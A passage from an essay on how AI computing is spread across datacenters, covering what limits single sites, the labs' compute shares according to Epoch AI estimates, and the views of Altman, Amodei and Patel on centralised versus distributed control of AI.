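### Running copies at several sites

Separate tasks don't have this problem. As Erdil points out, copies that serve different requests don't need to communicate once each request has reached its copy. At 35 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 29 seconds to write, and sending the request halfway round the world and the answer back adds 0.2 seconds. Copies that work together can also be far apart if they only exchange messages. Even for a copy working at 100 times human speed, a 0.1-second delay is equivalent to a person waiting 10 seconds, which is quick for an email.

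AI companies already spread their computing across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 an Amazon campus in Indiana had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s for Anthropic, and that a site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000. Together they had a little over half of Anthropic's estimated total of 1.19 million. The rest was elsewhere, and the fleet included chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also rented Colossus 1. If Anthropic gets its "country of geniuses", it will probably run at several sites with different owners.

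Training lies between the two cases. Groups of chips can process different batches of text independently, but then they have to exchange gradients. A training step usually takes seconds, so a delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient at two bytes per weight is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. An operator therefore has to use many such links, compress the gradients, or exchange them less often.

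A model can be trained across more than one datacenter. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network for training that joins its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart. AI companies rarely disclose how they divided a training run, so it is hard to know how common this was in 2026. The later stages of training should be easier to spread out, because copies of the model spend much of that time attempting tasks, which is ordinary inference.

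### What limits a single site

If copies can work at several sites, they don't all need to be in one place. Operators build large sites mainly for the convenience of having chips, power lines and staff together, and that advantage shrinks as a site outgrows what the surrounding area can supply.

Electricity is the most obvious limit. A five-gigawatt site would need about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The grid must have enough spare generation and high-voltage lines to supply it, unless the operator builds its own power stations. Altman called energy the binding constraint on building chips in an interview with Cowen (2025), *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

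Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Sandberg notes that this limits the size of any compact computer, because doubling its width multiplies its volume, and so its heat, by eight, but its surface area by only four. By his formula, a solid ball of electronics that produced 100 kilowatts per cubic metre, roughly the density of a GB200 rack, and lost heat only by radiation could have a radius of at most 1.7 metres if it had to stay below 1,000 kelvin. Datacenters avoid this limit by leaving space between racks and carrying the heat away in water and air. Removing one gigawatt purely by evaporation would take about 35,000 tonnes of water a day. Closed systems use far less water but more electricity. Spreading the chips out makes them easier to cool, but signals then take longer to travel between them.

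A site with a fixed power supply can still grow by replacing its chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the world's AI chips could serve 4.6 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier, although their peak arithmetic speed had grown only 2.6-fold. Epoch calculates that a GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents with 262,000 tokens of stored context as the older H200. It draws about one and a half times as much power, so it can serve about five times as many agents per watt. In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 achieved only about half of its calculated output. Epoch expects the next generation, Vera Rubin, to improve on the GB300 by about 2.2 times per chip.

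The supply of chips also limits how much of the world's computing one site could hold. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold during 2026, Colossus 2 would hold less than 3% of it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

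One of the largest planned sites is near Amarillo, Texas, where the developer Fermi America has announced a campus of up to 11 gigawatts. Meta has said Hyperion could eventually reach five gigawatts, and OpenAI is a partner in a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Five gigawatts of hardware with as much computing per watt as Colossus 2 would equal about 6 million H100s. At Epoch's figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, it would cost over $40 billion a year.

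Whether companies finish such sites depends partly on politics. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that many candidates in November's American elections campaigned against datacenters. Money seems less of an obstacle for now. The five largest builders invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

### Who has the computing

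One company could control a great deal of AI without having it all at one site. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI had used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave more detailed figures in September. The shares in the table are based on an assumed world total equivalent to 16 million H100s in operation.

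| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

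The five laboratories' totals add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. If new chips take six months to come into use instead of three, the world total falls to about 12 million and the laboratories' share rises to about half. A five-gigawatt site could therefore match what all five had at the end of 2025.

Much of the remaining computing runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open models, but the leading companies may soon take over much of it. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Once the two companies used most of the world's chips, they could grow only as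 fast as chip production, and quadrupling every year would then require investment to more than double annually.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and rents some of it to Anthropic. The owners have some power over the laboratories because they could in principle refuse to renew a contract. But the laboratories control the weights, and a single company's model may be running in datacenters that belong to many owners. In that case, counting sites or owners would make AI look less concentrated than it is.

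### One country of geniuses, or several

In his New Delhi speech, Altman presented a choice between unilateral control and decentralised power. He said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong to avoid having "one thing go mega wrong" (Digital Watch's transcript). He also said that new forms of government would have to prevent problems such as very unequal access to computing, and suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. His warning also applies to his own company, OpenAI, which is increasing its share of the world's computing faster than almost anyone.

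Amodei is more worried about who gets the technology first. When Patel asked him why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter, he gave three reasons. If attack is easier than defence, either side could destroy the other. Even if it isn't, neither side would know whose AI would win, and two governments that each put their chances of winning at 90% are more likely to fight than two that expect to lose. An authoritarian government could also use AI to control its people so thoroughly that nobody could remove it from power.

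Patel replied that this is an argument against letting anyone else have AI. He also doubted that one country's lead would settle the matter at some decisive moment, since progress so far has been gradual and everybody keeps getting more AI. Trade with China since the 1970s made a billion people much better off without changing the country's system of government. A country like North Korea might need only a mediocre AI to keep its rulers in power, so another country's lead in AI wouldn't prevent the oppression that Amodei fears.

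That last objection is strong against Amodei's third reason but doesn't affect the other two. Amodei accepts that other countries will get powerful AI eventually. He wants democracies to be ahead when governments negotiate the rules, and he would sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers but not the chips or datacenters. Altman's principle conflicts with this plan if it applies to countries as well as companies, because keeping the lead in a few democracies is also a form of centralisation.

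There are already enough chips for several countries to have a large datacenter each. More than 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to Understanding AI. If only a fifth of the 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025 were elsewhere, those 3.2 million would still be enough for two sites the size of Colossus 2. But the chips outside the United States belong to many owners in many countries, so a government that wanted such a site would have to buy most of its chips. Amodei's plan therefore depends on export controls. He told Patel that the United States keeps selling chips to China because "there's so much money riding on it".
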